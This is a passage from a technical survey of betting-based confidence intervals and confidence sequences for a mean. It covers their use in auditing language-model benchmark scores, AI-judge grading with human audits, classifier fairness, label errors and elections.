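Zhu and Duchi's other test extends the exact binomial test to any nonnegative data. In large samples, it detects small differences as well as any valid test can, unlike the hindsight bet. In their simulations on independent data, it had substantially more power than the betting and empirical Bernstein tests.

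Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's work is also relevant to Davison and Rodionov's objection to requiring a known range, because a lower limit for the mean requires knowing only the lower end of that range. For example, a company can calculate a lower limit for its average revenue per customer without knowing the largest possible purchase. Some restriction on the distribution is still necessary. Bahadur and Savage showed in 1956 that if any distribution with a finite mean is possible, no valid one-sided test rejects a false value of the mean more often than it rejects a true one.

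### Betting toward the normal approximation

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas combine the normal approximation's width with the betting method's weaker assumption. They first imagine an experiment in which the data are exactly normal and the best test for a fixed n is known. At any point during the experiment, one can calculate the probability p that the test will eventually reject. Their gambler bets so that wealth, as a fraction of the target 2/α, follows p. Since p ends at either 0 or 1, the gambler ends with nothing or the target.

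The new rule replaces the √(2 ln(T/K)) in the STaR-Bets formula with φ(z)/p, where p = K/T, z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, and φ is the normal density. At α = 0.05, the new factor starts at 2.34, compared with 2.72 for STaR-Bets. When the gambler is halfway to the target, it is 0.80, compared with 1.18, so the new gambler protects a strong position more carefully.

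The method uses the normal experiment only to choose the bets. The bets themselves are still predictable and capped, so coverage holds for every n without assuming normality. For independent draws from one distribution, the half-width approaches 1.96σ/√n at α = 0.05. The method always returns an interval, and an analyst can find its two ends without scanning a grid. For ten passes in ten trials, the default settings give a lower limit of 0.692, the same as the exact binomial interval.

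Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas tested 99% intervals on nine distributions, with up to a million observations. With a million observations, the new interval was within 0.81% of the normal width in every case. On six ordinary distributions, it was often longer than Gaffke's interval in small samples and nearly the same length in large ones, but on three low-variance distributions it was generally shorter.

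They get even shorter intervals by adding randomness. For each side, the analyst draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and excludes m if the final wealth K reaches 2U/α instead of 2/α. For a given K, this happens with probability at most αK/2. Because K averages at most 1 when m is the true mean, the error on each side is still at most α/2. These intervals were shorter than Gaffke's at most sample sizes, with exceptions mainly in small samples, and came within 0.11% of the normal width at a million observations.

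Because the randomized rule depends on a random draw U, two analysts with the same data can report different intervals. With no data, every candidate has a wealth of 1, and at α = 0.05 the rule returns an empty interval about 5% of the time. The guarantee also fails if the analyst redraws U until the result looks good. The version without randomness is easier to defend when someone else has to check the result, and in large samples its intervals are almost as short.

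The normal width is the wrong target when α is extremely small. *Asymptotic optimality theory of confidence intervals of the mean* (Deep, Bassamboo and Juneja, 2025) shows that if n grows more slowly than ln(1/α), the width of every valid interval approaches the whole range. If n grows in proportion to ln(1/α), intervals based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence attain the smallest possible width. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas reach both limits by placing a small share of the stake on a mixture of constant bets. With 1,000 observations and α = 0.05, that share is about 0.4%.

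### Shorter intervals for finite lists

When sampling without replacement, uncertainty shrinks as the list runs out. Once an evaluator has graded half of a long list, the normal-approximation interval is about 29% shorter than for independent draws. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas adjust their bets for this effect. They tested 99% intervals on lists of 4,000 items, drawing between 10% and 90% of each list in 200 random orders. On all six ordinary kinds of list, their interval was shorter than Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting interval, even with the running intersection, and stayed close to the normal width. On pass/fail lists, it was also close to the exact interval.

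In *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2026) use the probability that a sample's makeup differs from the list's. A rate function describes how quickly that probability shrinks as the sample grows. For scores that take only a few possible values, they prove a lower limit on the interval's width and construct a valid interval whose width matches that limit up to constants when α is very small.

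That interval is too wide for ordinary use. Its allowance for approximation error grows with the number of possible scores and the logarithm of the list's length. For a pass/fail list of 1,000 items and α = 0.05, the allowance makes the interval roughly three and a half times as wide.

For scores anywhere between 0 and 1, they offer a shorter interval with a weaker guarantee. Over a sequence of ever longer lists, with α shrinking fast enough, the interval misses the true mean only finitely many times. This doesn't guarantee any particular coverage on any one list. In simulations with 500 draws from lists of 1,000 items, its width was between those of the normal approximation and Bardenet and Maillard's interval, which guarantees coverage at every sample size.

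## Using the intervals to evaluate and audit models

### How well a model scores, and when to stop testing

An evaluator with a confidence sequence can use the results so far to decide when to stop grading questions. Two possible rules are to stop when the interval is short enough, for example at a half-width of 0.05, or when the whole interval lies on one side of a pass mark. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the second rule to one prompt at a time, sampling answers until the interval for the failure rate lies entirely above or below the allowed rate. The paper's Hoeffding-type interval shrinks slightly too fast to be anytime-valid when the true failure rate is one half, but the same rule works with a betting confidence sequence.

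An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model's pass rate is above or below a pass mark can skip the grid of candidates and play two games against the mark, one betting that the rate is higher and the other that it is lower. Each game can start with a full stake of 1 and stop when wealth reaches 1/α, because only one of the two verdicts can be wrong. If the true pass rate is 80% and α = 0.05, wealth under the best constant bet typically reaches 20 after about 120 questions for a pass mark of 70%, 430 for 75%, and 2,500 for 78%. The evaluator therefore needs a maximum number of questions and a third verdict of "undecided" for models close to the mark.

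If a test stops as soon as the model is clearly above the required pass rate, it tends to stop after a lucky run, so the sample average at that point overstates the model's true pass rate. The interval still has its stated coverage when the test stops this way.

Hsu and Shekhar use the width rule and try to reach the target sooner by choosing which questions to ask. From the records of earlier models on the same questions, they predict the new model's chance of passing each one. Before each query, the evaluator sets a probability of drawing each of the N questions, and the gambler then bets on

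average prediction + (result − prediction) / (N × probability of drawing that question)

The expected value of this quantity is the model's average over the whole list, no matter how poor the predictions are. Good predictions make the quantity less variable, so wealth grows faster.

Choosing informative questions more often makes the others rare, and dividing by a rare question's small probability can produce a large value. One such result could wipe out a large bet, so the gambler has to bet less in every round. Against m = 0.5, the largest upward bet is 0.67 when all questions are equally likely, but it falls to 0.095 if even one question has a tenth of that probability.

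Hsu and Shekhar tried four rules for choosing among 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They simulated five new models with average pass rates from 16% to 94% and set target half-widths from 0.025 to 0.075. No rule needed the fewest questions for every model, and with betting intervals, uniform random draws were competitive for all five. Intervals built from likelihood ratios were usually shorter than betting intervals when the simulation supplied the true pass probabilities, but wrong predictions degraded them more. Their program reports the range between surviving grid points, which they warn is not valid in general. It can also draw the same question twice, which wastes a query if the model always answers the same way.

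In *CELEUS* (2026), the evaluator also draws from a fixed pool and keeps separate accounts for upward and downward bets. It uses limits set before each draw to rescale the weighted estimate to between 0 and 1, so the betting method still works when the estimate's original range is much wider.

### Combining AI judgements with human labels

A language model used as a judge can grade every answer cheaply, but it may err consistently in one direction. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the average human label when AI judges grade every item and people check only some. Their method uses the AI grades and earlier human labels to set the probability that a person checks each item, then selects items at random with those probabilities.

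Suppose an item has a one-in-ten chance of being audited. If it is audited, a person labels it and the label counts ten times. Otherwise, the item counts as zero. Its expected contribution is 1/10 × 10 × the label, which equals the label. The weighted average is therefore unbiased even when the audited items are unrepresentative.

Counting every unaudited item as zero adds a lot of noise, so the gambler bets on a corrected prediction. For an unaudited item this is the prediction alone, and for an audited one it is

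prediction + (human label − prediction) / audit probability

With a prediction of 0.5 and an audit probability of 1/10, an audited item scores 5.5 if the label is 1 and −4.5 if it is 0. Across all predictions between 0 and 1, scores can range from −9 to 10. When testing m = 0.5, a gambler betting that the mean is higher must therefore keep λ at or below 0.105 to keep their wealth from going negative. The limit would be 2 with unweighted labels.

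Gao and colleagues therefore set a minimum audit probability. A lower minimum saves labels on predictable items but requires smaller bets. Above the minimum, the probability is proportional to the estimated spread of the human label, given the data the program already has on the item. In their simulations, this rule needed about 10% fewer human labels than uniform audits to reach a half-width of 0.03. Auditing the items on which AI judges disagreed did markedly worse than uniform audits. Judges can disagree about an item whose human label is easy to predict.

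These are the average numbers of human labels needed for a half-width of 0.05 at α = 0.05:

| Data | Quantity estimated | Gao and colleagues | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (votes between two chatbot answers) | How often an AI judge agrees with the human choice | 870 | 1,100 |
| AllSides (news articles) | Average political leaning, from 0 for left to 1 for right | 483 | 566 |
| Misinfo (news headlines) | Share that is misinformation | 616 | 742 |

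RASI, the best competing method, also adapts its audits to the predictions, and Gao and colleagues gave it a betting interval too. The saving was larger for narrower target intervals, reaching 23% on AllSides at a half-width of 0.03.

A plain random sample of human labels, with no AI judge and a size fixed in advance, would need about 700 labels to reach the same half-width on Chatbot Arena by the hedged interval's large-sample formula, and 360 by the normal approximation. For Misinfo the figures are 730 and 380. Much of the labeling in the table is therefore needed to allow stopping at any time. The predictions do narrow the interval. On synthetic data with about 2,000 labels and a single planned look, Gao and colleagues reached a half-width of 0.017, compared with about 0.022 for random labels alone. Both figures rely on large-sample approximations.

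The anytime guarantee requires random audits with known probabilities, but it doesn't require the judges to be accurate. Coverage held in simulations where all the judges shared a bias, and where they all failed together on about 8% of the items.

### Whether a classifier treats two groups alike

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, test whether a model's average output is the same for two groups. Each round takes one output from each group and multiplies the wealth by

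1 + λ(output for the first group − output for the second)

If the two groups have equal averages, the game is fair. Rescaling the difference from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] moves zero to 0.5, so this is equivalent to the game against m = 0.5. The auditor declares the model unfair when wealth reaches 1/α. For example, restricting both groups to people who repaid their loans tests whether creditworthy applicants in each group are equally likely to be approved, a criterion known as equal opportunity.

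Chugg and colleagues set λ between −1/2 and 1/2 with the online-learning rule ONS. On models trained on credit, census and health insurance data, they compared betting with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone produces. In some cases, repeating the permutation test on each new batch without a correction flagged fair models more than half the time. Halving the permitted error with each batch made the test valid for a stable model, but it then needed more data than betting. The expected length of a betting audit is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap, so a gap half as large takes about four times as long to find.

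A regulator may allow a gap up to some tolerance ε. Chugg and colleagues then subtract ε from the difference and play one game in each direction, both with a target of 2/α. Implementations should restrict λ to zero or above, because the paper's range includes negative bets, which increase wealth when the gap is smaller than ε. With ε = 0.1 and two groups that are each approved half the time, the best constant negative bet typically brings wealth to 40, the target for α = 0.05, in under 400 rounds, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model is unfair.

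Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, also audit against a tolerance, but they use generalized likelihood ratios instead of bets. Their auditor finds the best-fitting pair of approval rates among pairs with a gap above 0.05 and the best-fitting pair among those with a smaller gap, then takes the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two pairs. The audit stops when the logarithm of this ratio rises to 2.77 or falls to −1.56. Choosing the best-fitting rates after seeing the data is like choosing a bet in hindsight, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. Pitsiorlas and colleagues claim no exact error guarantee.

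They audited classifiers that predict whether a person has a high income, with at most 4,000 queries and 20 runs per setting. On the Adult dataset, one model predicted high income for men and women at rates that differed by 0.17. To detect this gap, the auditor needed an average of 191 queries when it saw only the model's decisions and 77 when it saw logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. On data from the American Community Survey, where the gap was 0.09, it needed 2,349 and 708 queries, respectively. However, the logit audits compare average scores, and groups with equal average scores can still receive high-income predictions at different rates.

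Using only decisions, the survey audit reached the right verdict in 75% of runs, while a fixed sample of 4,000 was right every time. For equal opportunity on the Adult dataset, where the gap was 0.075, 80% of the runs ended undecided. The fixed sample was always right there because it used all 3,362 eligible people, the same pool that defined the right answer. In another setting, two of 20 runs declared a compliant model in violation.

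The test by Chugg and colleagues can detect unfairness but can't certify compliance. To certify compliance, an auditor can run a betting game against each value in a grid of possible gaps and wait until the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −ε and ε.

### How far wrong labels distort a score

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in widely used machine learning benchmarks are wrong. Correcting these labels can change one model's accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. It can change the difference between two models by up to 6.6 points, because a single correction can change one model's answer from right to wrong and the other's from wrong to right.

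Their main case is a set of 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, where payments for conservation may depend on a diversity score. Expert review is expensive, so they group the records by submitted label and camera station and predict how often each group is wrong. They sample more often from large groups with uncertain labels, but every unreviewed record keeps some chance of selection. The gambler bets on a predicted score plus a weighted correction, as in the audits by Gao and colleagues. The wealth formula is Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's, with upward and downward accounts that each have a threshold of 2/α. They never review a record twice, and the estimate uses the exact values of the reviewed records.

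The table gives the median number of reviews needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to a half-width of 0.02, at 95.5% confidence:

| Method | Kenya | CIFAR-10N (images) | ReImageNet (images) | CleanCoNLL (names in text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, prioritized reviews | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| Betting, random reviews | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's earlier confidence sequence | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |
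| Serfling's interval, fixed sample | 4,154 | 4,332 | 4,112 | 4,670 |
| Normal approximation, fixed sample and known variance | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |

Betting needs fewer reviews than the earlier confidence sequence, and most of that reduction occurs even when the items to review are chosen at random. Prioritizing items reduces the number of reviews by another 4% to 26%. On the first two datasets, betting also needs fewer reviews than the normal approximation because it uses predictions, while the normal approximation uses only a plain sample.

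How far a score is off depends on which labels are wrong, as well as on their share. In Kenya, the submitted labels imply a diversity (roughly, the effective number of species) of 8.16, but the experts' labels give 4.94. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common species changes the score little.

This diversity score is the exponential of the entropy of the species mix, so it isn't an average that a gambler can bet on directly. For the upper limit, Lin and colleagues replace the entropy curve with a tangent, which is an average of known contributions that the gambler can bet on. The tangent never lies below the curve, so an upper limit for it also holds for the entropy. For the lower limit, they use convex optimization to exclude every species mix with too little entropy. Ratios such as the F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, are simpler.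 A/B equals r exactly when A − rB is zero, so the gambler can bet on that difference. Across five scores that aren't simple averages, prioritizing cut the number of reviews by 36% to 71% compared with random selection.

Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian interval that relies on a model of the labelling errors. It reached a relative precision of 5% on the diversity score after a median of 250 reviews. When the audit stopped, the interval contained the true score in 96 of 100 runs, but it had done so at every check in only 71. Coverage could therefore have been much worse if the audit had stopped for another reason.

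Election audits are an older use of sampling from a finite list. Each ballot scores 1 for the reported winner, 0 for the loser and 1/2 if it is invalid, so the reported winner really won if the average is above 1/2. In *RiLACS* (2021), Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas use the reported totals to set the bets. If the winner has 55% of the vote and the totals are right, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 600 ballots. Wrong totals can lengthen the audit, but the chance of confirming a false winner stays at or below α.

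### Problems that come from the data

A valid interval can still mislead if the test items differ from those the model gets in use. Suppose a model passes 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. It scores 80% on a benchmark with one hard question in five, but only 65% in use if half the questions are hard. An evaluator can't detect this difference from the wealth, and has to compare the benchmark with usage records and look at pass rates by type of question. Chugg and colleagues correct for the difference by weighting each output by its frequency in the population divided by its frequency in the sample, so a hard question here would count 2.5 times. The larger weights again force smaller bets, and the auditor must know the frequencies, or at least how far off the estimates might be.

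Related items can make the interval too short. If a test has 100 passages with ten questions each, and a model gets either all ten right or all ten wrong with equal chances, treating the 1,000 results as independent gives a hedged half-width of about 0.043. The standard error is 0.05, so the interval would miss the average over all such passages about 39% of the time. Results that agree more within passages than between them are a sign of this problem. The evaluator can fix it by averaging each passage's ten results and betting once per passage. Drawing questions at random from the fixed list also preserves the guarantee, but only for the average of that list. Lin and colleagues found that corrections clustered strongly by camera station, and they used this to improve their predictions by treating stations as separate groups.

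The mean may also drift, for example if a company updates its model during the test. The early and late averages may differ, or the running intersection may become empty, but a slow drift may leave no visible sign. The fairness test allows the two groups' averages to drift as long as they stay equal in every round. Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. Betting kept its error guarantee, while the corrected permutation test raised too many false alarms. Gao and colleagues assume a stable population and leave drift to future work. For an ordinary pass rate, the evaluator should record the model version and start a new sequence after each update.

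If the grader is biased, the interval narrows around the wrong value, and only independent regrading can reveal the bias. Gao and colleagues use human audits to correct AI judges, but they assume the human labels contain no errors. Lin and colleagues likewise treat the experts' labels as the truth. If a further check shows that at most 2% of the labels are wrong, the evaluator can allow for them by moving each end of the interval outward by 0.02.

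Comparing many models creates more chances for error, and the top score is the one most likely to have been inflated by luck. To make the intervals for 20 models valid simultaneously, the evaluator can divide α by 20, which lengthens each hedged interval by about 35%. When two models answer the same questions, betting on the difference between their scores removes the noise from questions that both tend to answer correctly or both tend to answer incorrectly. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects. Claims that one model outranked another were justified only after the analysis accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

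Chugg and colleagues test several groups at once by playing a game between each neighbouring pair and raising the wealth each game must reach in proportion to the number of games. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) also uses a separate game for each stream of data. An auditor who only wants to know whether *any* of K streams has a problem can average the wealth across the games. The average reaches 1/α no later than any single game reaches K/α, but it doesn't identify the stream at fault. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) cover whole leaderboards, where each new model adds a comparison with every model already listed.
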